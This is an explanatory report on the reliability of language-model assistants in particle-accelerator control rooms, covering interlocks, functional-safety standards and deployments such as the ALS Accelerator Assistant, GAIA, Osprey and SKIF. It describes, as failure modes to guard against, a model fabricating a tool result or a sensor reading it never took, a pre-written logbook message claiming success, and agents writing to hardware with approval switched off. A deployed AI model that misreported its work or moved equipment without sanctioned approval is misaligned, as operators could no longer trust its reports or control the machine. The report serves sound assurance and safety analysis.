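# Reliability and Assurance of Language Models in Safety-Critical Control Systems, with Particle Accelerators as the Main Case

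## Accelerators, their protection systems and language models

A particle accelerator uses electric fields to bring charged particles close to the speed of light and magnetic fields to keep them on course. At a collider, physicists bring two beams together and study the particles that the collisions produce. At a synchrotron light source, researchers use the X-rays that fast electrons emit when magnets bend their path. Operators run both kinds of machine from a control room, using software that controls the power supplies and pumps and reads the sensors. In the last few years, some laboratories have begun to connect language models to that software. A language model is a large neural network, trained on text, that answers requests in words, code or structured commands. It can find a signal or draft a script in seconds, but it can also be wrong. The harm a wrong answer can do depends largely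 on the safeguards between the model and the equipment, and accelerators had many such safeguards long before language models arrived.

### The machine and its signals

*Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines* (Schmidt, 2016) lists the main parts of a ring-shaped accelerator. Some magnets bend the beam, others focus it, and small correctors trim its path. Fast pulsed magnets, called kickers, push beam into and out of the ring. Radio-frequency (RF) cavities, hollow metal chambers that hold an oscillating electric field, give the particles a push on each pass. The power for that field often comes from klystrons, vacuum tubes that greatly amplify a weak radio signal. Pumps keep the beam pipe under vacuum, because particles that hit gas molecules drop out of the beam. Water cools the ordinary magnets and cavities, while superconducting magnets need liquid helium. These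 systems are coupled, so a blocked water line can overheat a magnet and trip its power supply, and the first sign an operator sees may be the loss of the beam.

The Advanced Light Source (ALS) in Berkeley, California, has more than 230,000 process variables and more than 40 beamlines, the channels that carry X-rays to separate experiments. These figures come from *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* by Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2026), who built a language-model assistant for the ALS. Whenever the beam is interrupted, dozens of experiments lose at least 30 minutes and can lose several hours. No single person knows the whole machine, so operators often have to call in a specialist.

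*Process Variables*, a help page from the British research facility ISIS, describes a process variable (PV) as a named piece of information that software can read, monitor or change. The term comes from EPICS, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System, which many accelerators use. According to the EPICS documentation, an EPICS control system consists of one or more input/output controllers, each of which loads databases of records. A record has a unique name, a type that fixes its behaviour, and often a link to hardware. Software controls a device by writing a value to the right PV, for example to change the current in a magnet.

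PV names at the ALS follow the pattern SysSubSys:DeviceID:Signal, as *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in ALS EPICS Event Logs* (2025) records. *From Natural Language to Control Signals* (2025) describes how EPICS conventions give a controllable quantity two or three PVs: a setpoint (the value someone requested), a readback (the value the equipment reports) and sometimes a command. These PVs have similar names but different meanings. For example, a magnet's setpoint shows how much current someone requested, not whether the magnet has current.

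### Control, machine protection and personnel protection

Large accelerators use separate systems to control the machine, protect it from damage and keep staff safe, although people often speak of "the control system" as if it did all three.

Operational control exists to produce good beam. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk et al., 2026) describes a mixture of methods at Fermilab, near Chicago, whose control system handles over 500,000 devices, setpoints and readbacks. Operators set some values by hand. Feedback loops measure a quantity and correct it towards a target, and feedforward controllers use a mathematical model to act before an error appears. Any of these methods can do harm even when it works as designed. Schmidt gives an example from March 2011 at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the 27 km proton ring at CERN near Geneva. A beam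 position monitor began to give a false reading, the feedback system kept steering the beam to correct an offset that did not exist, and the beam was lost within seconds. Schmidt also lists, among possible faults, an operator typing 0.01 instead of 0.001.

Machine protection exists to prevent damage when control goes wrong. *Collimation* (Fuster-Martinez, 2026) gives the LHC's design energy as 362 megajoules (MJ) per beam, and CERN has since run it at about 430 MJ per beam. *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (Wenninger, 2016) equates the design figure with the energy of 80 kg of explosives. In simulations reported in *Machine Protection, Interlocks and Availability* (2017), a full stray beam passes through 20 m of copper. At full energy, a sudden loss of only 0.005% of the beam, or about 18 kilojoules, is enough to cause damage, according to *Risk and Machine Protection for Stored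 Magnetic and Beam Energies* (Todd and Kwiatkowski, 2016).

Apart from kicker failures, the fastest failure in Schmidt's analysis starts when the power supply trips for a group of ordinary magnets near two of the experiments. After about 0.7 milliseconds, the beam has shifted by one standard deviation of its width. After 10 milliseconds, it has moved by 14 standard deviations, enough to destroy the collimators, the movable blocks that normally shave off stray particles. The protection system therefore has to detect the fault and remove the beam in less than a millisecond.

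The LHC's beam interlock system does this with very little logic. An interlock is a simple, independent device or circuit that blocks an action or stops the machine when a condition fails. In 2016 the LHC's system had 189 inputs, from sources that included about 4,000 beam loss monitors. Beam may circulate only while every required input signals permission. If any of those signals is lost, dedicated loops carry a signal round the ring that triggers the kicker magnets, which deflect the beam towards a 10 m carbon block. The whole sequence takes at most about 270 microseconds, or three turns of the beam.

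Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, puts the timing requirement as an inequality:

t(detection) + t(logic) + t(communication) + t(actuation) + t(physical response) < t(available)

The right-hand side is the time from the start of the fault until nothing can prevent the damage. Neither people nor language models can meet this condition for a fast beam failure. If a model took two seconds to reply, the beam would go round the LHC some 22,000 times. Some kicker failures are too fast even for the interlock, so CERN relies on fixed absorbers in the stray beam's path.

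Operators have buttons that feed the interlock, but since every input must agree, a button can only take permission away. During commissioning, staff may also mask certain inputs. These masks are allowed only while a separate system, using the measured beam current and energy, rates the beam as too weak to damage equipment.

Schmidt's design rules explain why these protection systems are so simple. If somebody unplugs the cable that triggers the beam dump, the kickers must fire. Critical functions should not rely on complex software that runs under an operating system and needs the general computer network. Nobody should be able to change the most critical parameters remotely. Few kinds of software fit these rules as poorly as a language model.

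None of this protects against a failure that people have not foreseen or have underestimated. In September 2008 a defective joint between two LHC magnets set off an electric arc and released around 600 MJ of magnetic energy, with no beam in the affected magnets. CERN had to repair or replace 53 magnets and did not finish recommissioning until November 2009. Sakharov notes that the flow of escaping helium substantially exceeded the worst case that an earlier risk analysis had considered credible.

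Personnel protection has a different purpose, which is to keep people away from radiation. The *Conceptual Design Report of Super Tau-Charm Facility* (2025), for a planned collider, reduces it to two rules: nobody enters a zone where the machine is producing radiation, and the machine produces no radiation where somebody is present. In the *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025), for a possible successor to the LHC, the conventional control system stops the accelerator before people go in. A separate access safety system then blocks any restart and keeps checking that the block holds, so the guarantee of safety does not depend on the control system.

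Protecting people can conflict with protecting the machine. If someone intrudes into the LHC tunnel during operation, the access system drives solid stoppers into the path of the beam. Todd and Kwiatkowski say that this design sacrifices the machine to protect people. The access system also signals the beam interlock to dump the beam, which spares the machine, but people's safety does not depend on the dump working.

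An alarm protects nothing by itself. Sakharov distinguishes alarms, which give information, from interlocks, which change what the machine can do next. A language model that only reads and explains alarms gives information, but one that can write to a process variable (PV) can change what the machine does.

### Functional safety

Engineers call the discipline behind such systems functional safety, and its basic standard is IEC 61508. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical national edition of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, repeats the standard's definitions. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems and other risk-reduction measures working correctly. A safety function is an action that a protective system must perform to reach or keep a safe state when a particular hazardous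 event threatens. The action must be testable, so "stop the beam when a tunnel door opens" qualifies but "operate safely" does not.

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 that sets how rarely a safety function may fail, with 4 the strictest. To match effort to risk, designers set the grade by estimating how often a hazard would arise and how bad it would be without protection. The *Feasibility Study for BioLEIR* (2018), on a proposed irradiation facility at CERN, plans to allocate levels to the barriers of its personnel protection system in this way. CERN borrowed the idea for the LHC's machine protection, which the law does not require, and called the grade a "protection integrity level". Aful​l beam deflected by a failed power supply rates 3 or 4 because the failure is probable and the repair could take many months. A thin measuring wire that accidentally sweeps through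 an intense beam rates 1 because the likely loss is the wire. A SIL applies to a whole safety function, including its sensors, logic and actuators, so calling a language model "SIL 2" is meaningless unless the function is specified.

Designers often split the required risk reduction among several barriers, and then a good deal hangs on whether these are really independent. Sakharov gives a simple formula for the probability that two barriers both fail:

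P ≈ q_cc + (1 − q_cc) · q₁ · q₂

Here q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each barrier fails by itself when needed, and q_cc is the chance that a common cause, such as a shared sensor or power supply, defeats both. If each barrier fails by itself once in 1,000 demands and there is no common cause, both fail together once in a million demands. Adding a common cause that occurs once in 10,000 demands makes both fail about once in 9,900, or about a hundred times as often, even though the common cause is only a tenth as likely as either barrier's own failure.

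Reliability, availability and safety are easy to mix up. Reliability is the probability that a device does its job without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Availability is the share of time it is ready to work. Safety is the absence of intolerable risk, so an accelerator that never starts is safe even though its availability is zero.

The beam loss monitors show how safety and availability can conflict. Even if each of the LHC's 4,000 monitors caused only one false beam dump in ten years, the ring would lose its beam about once a day. *Obtaining a record luminosity production in the Large Hadron Collider in 2025* (Wenninger, 2026) gives 1.8 hours as the minimum time from a dump to the next data. CERN could reduce false dumps by raising the monitors' thresholds, but a real loss would then go further before anything reacted. The opposite kind of fault is an interlock that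 has silently stopped working. Availability looks excellent, and the defect stays hidden until someone needs the interlock. Most of the case for language models in control rooms concerns availability, through quicker diagnosis and less lost time. That may well be a good reason to use one, but it is not evidence about safety.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole step. The usual conversion is

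p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. Imagine that a PV name is complete except for its ending and that only two endings are plausible, RB (readback) with a score of 2 and SP (setpoint) with a score of 1. At T = 1 the software picks RB 73% of the time and SP 27%. At T = 0.5 the split is 88 to 12, and as T approaches zero RB wins every time.

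This draw is the main reason the same question can produce different answers on different runs. An early difference affects the rest of the answer, because each token depends on the ones before it. A temperature of zero removes the draw but may leave some variation. Providers commonly process many requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which the computer adds and rounds numbers. The resulting tiny differences can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. Repeatable output can still be wrong. If the operator in the example needed the setpoint, a model run at low temperature would give the wrong name every time.

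By itself, the model can use only its weights (the numbers that define the network, set in training) and its input text. Retrieval software adds to that text by searching manuals, logbooks or a PV database and inserting passages that seem relevant. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request, for instance to read a certain PV. The tool layer, which is ordinary deterministic software, carries out the request or refuses it and returns the result as more text, from which the model continues. An agent is a model that runs in a loop of planning, calling tools and reading their results.

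Both additions help a great deal, because current facts can now come from the machine instead of from training. But the model still composes the answer, so it can misread a passage, request the wrong PV, or write a "result" for a call that never took place.

Such errors are called hallucinations, meaning output stated as fact that is false or unsupported by the data and documents available to the model. In an invented example, an operator at the ALS asks for the water temperature of a magnet, and the model offers SR07:QF1:WaterTemp, a name that fits the convention but matches no existing record. A consistent naming scheme makes this kind of error harder to spot, because anyone who knows the pattern can make up a convincing name. If the model then reports 31 °C without taking a reading, that is a fabricated result, a hallucination about a computation or command that never ran. A wrong name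 that does exist is a worse problem than a nonexistent one, because reading it returns a plausible number without an error, whereas an attempt to read a nonexistent name fails.

Logical inconsistency is a contradiction within an answer, between answers to equivalent questions, or between an answer and known rules of the plant. Suppose an RF cavity shuts down, and a model attributes this to the failure of the only pump on the cavity's water circuit but also states that water flow stayed normal throughout. Either statement could be true alone, but they can't both be true because this circuit has no normal flow without its pump. *Agentic System with Modal Logic for Autonomous Diagnostics* (2025) formally represents an agent's beliefs as a set of possible worlds, such as one in which the machine runs normally and another with a cooling fault, together with links that record which worlds the agent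 considers possible from each. The pump diagnosis is inconsistent because it fits none of the possible worlds. A consistent diagnosis fits at least one, but it can still be wrong about the actual world.

### Why testing and code review do not carry over unchanged

Engineers specify what conventional software must do, review the code against the specification, and then test it, especially near the limits. The LHC's rule for masking interlocks suits this method. In its original form, the rule allows masking only when beam intensity is below a limit that falls with beam energy E in proportion to E^−1.7. A reviewer can read the rule in a minute, and a tester can try values just above and just below the limit.

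A learned model gives a reviewer much less to check. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition describes difficulties with machine learning in general that are also significant for language models. Training data replace the specification, so a reviewer cannot trace a particular behaviour to a written requirement. Nobody could write a complete specification for a request like "explain why the beam dropped at 3 a.m." anyway. Reviewing the code also helps little, because the program that runs the network is short and ordinary, and the behaviour depends on billions of weights that no reviewer can read. Corrections are hard to isolate. In ordinary safety software each safeguard can have its own test, whereas new training examples that fix one fault in a model may interfere with the fix for another.

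Good test coverage is also harder to achieve for a language model. A tester of ordinary code can use its structure, for example by writing a case for every branch, but a neural network has no branches that correspond to situations in the plant. Its inputs are open-ended, because operators phrase the same question in many ways and the prompt may include old logbook entries, typing errors and half a page of alarms. Passing a thousand test questions is evidence of how the model handles those questions and similar ones, but it takes further work to establish how similar a question must be for the result to apply.

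Test results can become outdated when the model or the plant changes. Hellert and colleagues' assistant can use models on a computer inside the control-room network or send requests to outside companies. An outside vendor may replace or retune the model behind a product name while the laboratory's own code stays the same. The laboratory's earlier test results then apply to a model it no longer uses. A local copy with fixed weights avoids this problem, but the plant still changes as engineers rename signals and replace equipment. Miceli and colleagues recommend regular evaluation on Fermilab's own material and tell staff to treat every output as a suggestion that needs human oversight and testing.

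The tool layer is the only place where the old methods still apply in full. It is ordinary code, and its designers can give it a finite list of permitted actions. Engineers can specify it, read it line by line and test it at its limits, whichever model uses it.

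## What language models do in control rooms

The tools a laboratory connects to a language model determine what it can do to the machine. Some models can only search documents. Others can also read live signals, draft actions for an operator, or change settings after somebody approves. In a simulation study at DESY, the accelerator laboratory in Hamburg, the models' outputs went directly to the simulated magnets without human review. Errors can do more harm when a model has more access. A wrong answer about last week's logbook might waste ten minutes of somebody's time, whereas a wrong magnet setting can leave every experiment without beam.

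The published evidence is weakest where models have the most access to real machines. Developers of systems that write to working accelerators have mostly published worked examples. The DESY simulation study reports success rates for a complete control task and compares the models with conventional methods, but its models date from 2023 and early 2024.

### Documents and logbooks

The least risky job for a language model is to search text that staff have already written. *GAIA* (Mayet, 2024) describes an early assistant for ARES, a research accelerator at DESY. In one example, an operator asks whether colleagues had defined a new parking position for a piece of equipment that day. The assistant fetches the day's logbook entries and answers that they had, 7 mm from a holder, according to an entry from 18:14. The language model, Mixtral 8x7B, ran on a computing cluster that needed no connection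 to the control system. A client program inside the control network ran the searches and passed the results back as text.

The Advanced Photon Source (APS), a synchrotron light source near Chicago, now has a search service that covers machine logbooks, configuration records, work requests, operations discussions and technical reports. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of retrieval as the most readily available of the capabilities its authors want. The answers include citations, and clicking one opens the logbook entry next to the answer, so an operator can check a claim quickly. Du and colleagues do not report how often the answers are right.

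Fermilab's rule that every output is only a suggestion also applies to such tools. Miceli and colleagues add that users need training, that sensitive data should not go to outside companies' models, and that model-written code or documentation should go through version control and peer review. They also want models to support people's daily work instead of acting as autonomous agents.

That caution fits the state of automation at Fermilab. On a scale from 0 (constant human involvement) to 4 (hardly any), most of the laboratory's automation is at level 1 or below. Level 1 includes scripts that run a fixed beam scan. Scans that optimise settings as they go are level 2 and have largely stayed in development, with experts watching. An agent that planned and ran its own experiment would be more autonomous than most of the laboratory's conventional automation.

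### Live readings and drafted actions

A model that can read signals can help with diagnosis. GAIA could fetch the present value of a signal from the electron gun, the source of the beam, and then message a human expert to ask whether the value was correct. This use is modest but sensible, because the model leaves the judgement to the expert.

The APS has gone further with Osprey, a framework for control-room agents that originated at the ALS in Berkeley. Most of its use on the APS accelerators is read-only. In one case, the computers that read the beam position monitors were timing out, which removed the affected monitors from the system that keeps the beam on course. An agent went through two years of archived data, counted each unit's failures, separated brief glitches from real faults, and then listed the worst units for repair. After an expert checked the procedure, the team saved it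 as a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent can load when somebody asks for the survey again.

Another agent looked for the source of a 60 Hz wobble in the beam. The relevant power-supply readings come too fast to archive continuously, so the agent had to configure and fire the trigger that captures them. It found a pattern common to one family of magnets, as well as one power supply whose readings were well above those of its peers. The laboratory has scheduled that supply for inspection, and until then the diagnosis is a good but unconfirmed lead. Calling such an agent "read-only" can be imprecise, because firing a trigger is a command even if it doesn't affect the beam.

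At the ALS, an operator can ask the assistant to monitor the beam current and the temperature of an RF cavity. The assistant creates a display file that shows the archived history and keeps updating, so the operator doesn't have to look up PVs and type them in. The display remains available for later use, and any wrong PV would remain in it.

Developers at the APS are working on B-PILOT, a graphical program in which scientists build and queue measurements at several beamlines. Its optional chat panel, AutoPILOT, can look up devices and draft a command, which the user reviews before it joins the queue or runs. B-PILOT also works without the panel, so losing the language model does not stop an experiment. This property is useful for any control-room assistant and easiest to design in at the start.

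### The ALS Accelerator Assistant, step by step

The Accelerator Assistant at the ALS is the best-documented system that writes to a production machine. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) explains the framework it is built on. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) follows one request from the first message to the final plot.

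The request concerned insertion devices, arrays of magnets that make the electrons emit X-rays. Changing the gap between the arrays tunes the X-rays, but it also affects the electron beam. The user wanted to measure how the beam's vertical size varied with the gap, and whether it depended on the direction in which the gap had moved, an effect called hysteresis. One message asked the assistant to do the following:

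- find the smallest and largest gap of every device over the last three days
- write a script that moves each device from its largest gap to its smallest and back, with 30 points across the range
- wait 5 seconds at each point, then read the beam size five times at 5 readings per second
- plot beam size against gap

The software starts with task extraction, in which a language model condenses the conversation into a short, structured description of the task. The model may use the user's stored notes, facility documents and databases to determine what a term means. All later steps work from this description, so if the user had said to leave one device alone and the description omitted that instruction, those steps could change the device.

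Osprey then selects tools, which it calls "capabilities". A model decides separately whether each one is relevant, using a few examples written for that tool. Only the relevant tools' documentation goes into the next prompt. This keeps the prompt short however many tools a facility adds, which matters because specialised tools need long explanations. The drawback is that the planner cannot use a tool that the model has wrongly rejected. Osprey can repeat the selection if a later step fails, but a plan that runs without errors will not trigger this, even if it should have used the rejected tool.

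The model then writes a complete plan before the software calls any tool. The plan lists the steps and the earlier outputs each one needs. Many agents instead choose one action, look at the result and choose another. Hellert and colleagues argue that such agents can lose track of the goal, carry early errors into later steps and leave few natural points for a person to intervene. With a full plan, an operator can see during step one that step five would move hardware. If plan review is switched on, the operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps.

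In the plan for the scan, a small, fast model first turned "last three days" into a start and end time. A subsystem called PV Finder then had to identify the PVs the user meant by "ID gap" and "beam size". It searches a database of about 10,000 important PVs, a small part of the ALS total, and can do so only through a fixed set of search functions. The smaller database contains fewer similar names to confuse, and the fixed functions leave a record of the search. The agent can still pick a PV that exists but is not the one the user meant, and a facility has to measure how often this happens with its own signals.

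After fetching the gap histories from the archive, the assistant wrote Python programs. It uses three model calls for each program: one to plan it, one to specify the format of the results, and one to write code that fits both. Hellert and colleagues found that a single direct request for code can be brittle and tends to produce over-designed programs. Other software then analyses the code without running it, and a person may also review it. The code runs in a container, an isolated environment that restricts what the code can reach. Programs have read-only access by default, and any program that writes to the machine needs a separate mode.

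The assistant went through this process three times, first to find the smallest and largest gaps, then to run the scan, and finally to draw the plots. Only the scan wrote to the machine, and the ALS has configured the assistant to require an operator's approval for every write. The operator approves a script before it runs, and a sweep of 30 points in each direction sends about 60 gap settings to each device, so one approval can allow a few hundred movements across the ring. The operator has to read code to judge these movements in advance, which takes a different skill from watching a magnet respond.

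If a step fails, Osprey can retry it a limited number of times or make a new plan. Retrying an archive search is harmless, but retrying a write is riskier. Du and colleagues point out that the equipment may have accepted a command even if no reply arrives, so the software should check what happened before sending the command again.

The scan worked, and the plots showed no significant hysteresis. The measurement took about an hour, as it would have with a handwritten script, but preparation time fell from several hours to a few minutes. Hellert and colleagues call this a speedup of two orders of magnitude, which seems a bit generous because going from four hours to five minutes is a factor of about 50. On those figures, the whole job shrank from five hours to a little over one. The time for manual work is also an estimate of what an expert would typically need, since nobody timed experts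 on the same task.

That is still a large saving for a task that staff do too rarely to justify a dedicated program. However, one successful task is limited evidence of reliability. Hellert and colleagues do not report an error rate over a set of tasks, or how many plans operators rejected or scripts they had to fix. The result is also a weak check that the script read the right PV. They expected the beam size to show no hysteresis, but an unrelated, steady signal would have shown none either. A better test would include a case where the correct result is an obvious change that the wrong PV could not produce.

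### Other systems that change settings

GAIA could already write to a machine in 2024. Mayet asked it to cycle two magnets in parallel, which means taking them through a fixed sequence of currents, and then to post the result to the logbook. GAIA wrote a script from ready-made building blocks and displayed it with a prompt to confirm the run. The blocks came from a DESY toolkit in which each one represents something an operator would do by hand. Mayet thinks this makes mistakes less likely.

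The script had a small flaw. Its logbook message, which reported that both magnets "are now cycled", was fixed text that the model had written before the script ran. If the cycling had failed without raising an error, the script would still have logged a success. That entry would have been close to a fabricated result, although an ordinary program, not the model, would have posted it. A safer script would read the magnets back and build the message from those readings.

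Mayet also reported that answers could take a long time and that small changes in the wording of a request sometimes changed the outcome substantially. Occasionally the model's intermediate reasoning, which users normally did not see, was more useful than its final answer. He left measuring answer quality to future work. Two and a half years later, the models are far better, but published accounts of control-room assistants still contain few such measurements.

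On the accelerator side of the APS, the agents that change settings have a narrower job than the ALS assistant had in its scan. They measure the beam's emittance, roughly its spread in position and angle, at several places in the injector, the chain of smaller accelerators that feeds the main ring. They select a configuration, start an existing, validated routine that performs the magnet scan, and return the fitted values with plots. Where such a routine exists, Du and colleagues consider using it more robust than having the model write the control logic. A reviewer has to check the agent's choice of routine and a few parameters, which is much less work than checking a new program.

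Osprey can also let an agent write settings directly. The APS allows these writes only to listed channels, within set limits, and currently only for well-defined measurements. One reason for these restrictions is that the accelerator has a single control system with a few million channels and no natural way to give each agent its own part of the machine. Every beamline depends on that machine. Osprey also does not yet arbitrate between two agents that try to change the same subsystem. Du and colleagues report no practical problems from this so far but expect to need arbitration as more agents run at once.

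The newest system in this group is at SKIF, a synchrotron near Novosibirsk. РБК's *Ученые испытали ИИ-помощника для управления ускорителем СКИФ* (2026), a news story from 1 December, describes a chatbot that uses GigaChat, a Russian language model. An operator sets a task, the assistant proposes a plan, and it can control the equipment once the operator agrees. It can help tune the electron beam, correct its path and look for faults in the power systems. The developers tried it first on a digital twin, a simulation of the machine, and then in autumn 2026 on SKIF's real linear accelerator, under human supervision.

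This is a sensible order of testing, but the reports give no results except that the trial succeeded. Взгляд's *Ускоритель СКИФ получил виртуального помощника на базе GigaChat* (2026) says the developers trained the network on a thousand dissertations and the accelerator's design documents, whereas РБК says they merely used this material. The difference matters to an assessor because training would have changed the model's weights, so the original model's test results would no longer apply. If the assistant only looks things up, the weights stayed the same and the quality of the search matters more.

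The SKIF team hopes to extend the assistant to the whole accelerator complex. РБК quotes one of its scientists, Danila Nikiforov, as saying that staff on duty will not need to be as specialised once tasks are delegated to the assistant. This would save money and widen the pool of operators, but it conflicts with relying on the operator's approval as a safeguard, because a less specialised operator is presumably less likely to notice that a plausible plan is wrong.

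In Osprey, users can change the settings for plan review and approval with short typed commands while the system is running, and a facility can let some tasks run without approval. BAIT MCP, a tool server at the APS beamlines, has no approval step by design and leaves approval to whichever agent software connects to it. Du and colleagues warn that agent software without an approval step will move hardware with no review. Whether an operator approves every write depends on how the installation is configured at the time, so an assessor should check the configuration as well as the design.

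### The model as the controller

Kaiser, Lauscher and Eichler (2025), in *Large language models for human-machine collaborative particle accelerator tuning through natural language*, tested letting a language model choose every setting itself. They used a simulation of part of ARES, the accelerator that GAIA served. The task was to give the beam a requested position and size on a screen by adjusting five magnets, three that focus the beam and two that steer it.

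At each of up to 50 steps, the software gave the model the earlier settings and their results, and the model returned five new settings. The simulator then applied them and measured the beam. Kaiser and colleagues tried 14 language models with up to four prompts each, for 34 combinations in all. They ran each combination nine times, three times on each of three versions of the task.

Eighteen of the 34 combinations met at least one of the study's criteria for success, and three succeeded in all nine runs. A run counted as a success if it reduced the average error in the beam's position and size by at least 40 micrometres (µm), which is twice the accuracy of the real measurement. Kaiser, Eichler and Lauscher (2024) give an average starting error of about 2,000 µm in the preprint of the same study, so a run could count as a success after removing only 2% of a typical error.

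The comparison with other methods is more informative. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings. Extremum seeking makes small, regular changes and follows the direction that helps. The best conventional method was a small neural network that had learned in advance, by trial and error, how to tune this kind of beamline. The averages over nine runs come from the preprint:

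| Method | Final error (µm) | Average change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained tuning network | 16 | −99% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 100 | −93% |
| Extremum seeking | 457 | −71% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompt with numbers only | 962 | −50% |
| No change to the magnets | 1,967 | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompt that explains the magnets | 2,184 | +20% |
| Random settings | 7,677 | +487% |

GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the language models, left roughly ten times as much error as Bayesian optimisation, and its results varied a lot between runs. It did best when the prompt presented the task as a plain numerical problem, with no mention of an accelerator. When the prompt explained what each magnet does, the beam ended up worse on average than if the magnets had been left alone. GPT-4 Turbo did even worse with an accelerator prompt that left out these explanations, so they were not the cause of its poor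 results. Two other models, Gemma 2B and Mixtral 8x7B, did get worse with the explanations, and Kaiser and colleagues suspect that the longer text made the relevant numbers harder for those models to find. Some models also did better with an accelerator prompt than with the purely numerical one, so Kaiser and colleagues concluded that the prompt has to suit the particular model. Replacing the model therefore means testing the prompt again, even if its wording stays the same.

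Some models failed in a more basic way, by not producing the five numbers in a format the software could read. With the numbers-only prompt, the smallest Llama 2 model managed about 3 valid steps out of 50, even though the software gave it a second attempt at each step. This only ended the run in the simulation, but on a real machine, designers would have to decide in advance what the magnets should do when the next command does not arrive.

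The particular scores are out of date, and a current model would very likely do better. But there is almost no room to improve on the pre-trained network, which already removes 99% of the error on this task. The practical argument for language models has always been ease of setup. Conventional optimisers need an expert to set them up for every new tuning task, while an operator can describe a task to a language model in a sentence. If the model sets up and starts the optimiser, and the optimiser chooses the numbers, operators get both easy setup and the optimiser's tuning performance. The APS emittance scans divide the work in much the same way.

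### Outside accelerators

Process plants also use advisory assistants. Honeywell's operations assistant, for example, warns of developing problems and leaves the response to the operator. The Osprey team has tried its framework on a wind farm, but only in a tutorial. A user asks which turbines have performed badly over the past two weeks. The software plans six steps, retrieves 1,680 turbine readings and 336 wind-speed measurements, looks up the thresholds for good performance, and ranks the turbines. The tutorial demonstrates that the workflow carries over to another industry, but because all the readings come from mock data sources, it provides no evidence about how accurate the answers would be on a real wind farm.

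In an early 2026 field study of 13 sectors, practitioners named scattered documentation and a lack of verification as the main obstacles. Accelerator laboratories face both. The ALS could build PV Finder because it already had an organised database of its main signals, whereas Fermilab still has to scan paper documents before any model can search them. A laboratory can fix its documentation with enough staff time. Verification is harder, because somebody has to write realistic tasks, establish the right answers and count the errors. Nobody has yet reported such a count for an assistant with write access to a real accelerator.

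## Deciding which functions a language model may perform

If a laboratory has no measured error rate for a language model, it has to assume that some answers will be wrong when it decides which functions the model may perform. The decision then depends on what a wrong answer would lead to and which independent barrier would stop it from causing harm.

### What a wrong answer costs

Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, offer a simple scale for the first part of this judgement. APEXA is an agent at the APS that analyses X-ray data and can also move motors. Each of the 58 tasks in its benchmark carries a label for what a wrong action would cost on a live beamline:

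| Label | What is lost | Recovery | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Nothing | Not needed | Answering a physics question |
| C | Computing time | Run it again | Reducing a detector image to a one-dimensional pattern |
| P_R | Beam time | Minutes to hours | Moving a motor to its calibration position |
| P_I | Equipment | Repair | Driving a motor past its limit |

The scale usefully combines the size of a loss with the effort of undoing it, but it needs two changes before a control room can adopt it. It has no class for injury, which any facility with radiation or high voltage needs. It also rates every knowledge question as harmless, when the rating should depend on how the answer will be used. For example, an operator may ask for the highest safe current for a magnet and enter the answer as a setpoint.

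A stored error can also do harm after its first use. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a control program in testing at an ALS beamline, with a built-in agent that writes new control panels on request. In May 2026 a scientist asked for a panel to move samples between two vacuum chambers. The agent flagged one motor name as a doubtful match, but it assigned another, "LL Z", to the wrong device without warning. The scientist corrected both. If nobody had noticed the wrong assignment, every later user of that panel would have had a button that moved the wrong motor. The software keeps a history of its panels, so users can easily undo the change once someone discovers the error.

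For the second part of the judgement, a barrier counts only if the model's mistake cannot also defeat it. If a model picks the wrong PV and then plots that PV as evidence, an operator who checks the plot relies on the same mistake. This is the common cause in Sakharov's formula for two barriers. A second copy of the model reviewing the first is a weak barrier for a similar reason. A temperature switch on the magnet, with its own sensor and wiring, works the same whatever the model writes.

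### The scheme of ISO/IEC TR 5469

Clause 6 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the report behind the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, gives functional safety engineers a scheme for this kind of decision. It classifies each use of AI on two axes. The first, the usage level, describes how close the AI is to a safety function. The accelerator examples here do not come from the report.

| Usage level | Place of the AI | Accelerator example |
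|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a safety-related system, where it can make automatic decisions | A network that decides when to dump the beam |
| A2 | Inside a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A network that checks the health of interlock sensors |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A model that drafts beam-dump logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A model that drafts an interlock's status display |
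| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An agent whose settings cause extra interlock trips |
| D | Outside the safety function, and kept from affecting it | A logbook search on a separate computer |

The other axis, the technology class, depends on what engineers can demonstrate. They can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up for what the standards lack. For Class III, they can't identify such methods. One product can contain technology from several classes. For example, the software library that runs a neural network may be Class I while the trained network is Class II or III.

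The recommendation depends on both the class of the technology and the level at which it is used. Class I technology can use the existing standards at every level. Class II technology at levels A1 to C needs extra requirements, which designers derive from existing risk-reduction concepts and from the report's chapters on testing, architecture and development. Class III technology has no accepted route at those levels. When ISO and IEC published the report in January 2024, they knew of no set of properties and methods that would reduce the risk enough. At level D the existing standards suffice for all three classes, because the safety function does not depend on the AI. The AI may also keep learning in service at level D, whereas at the other levels all learning must finish beforehand.

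IEC 61508 ranks three ways to reduce risk: designing the hazard out, adding protective devices, and informing the user. TR 5469 provides methods only for the second. An assistant that answers questions from a safety manual arguably belongs to the third, so TR 5469 is of little help to people designing one.

### Where a general-purpose language model falls

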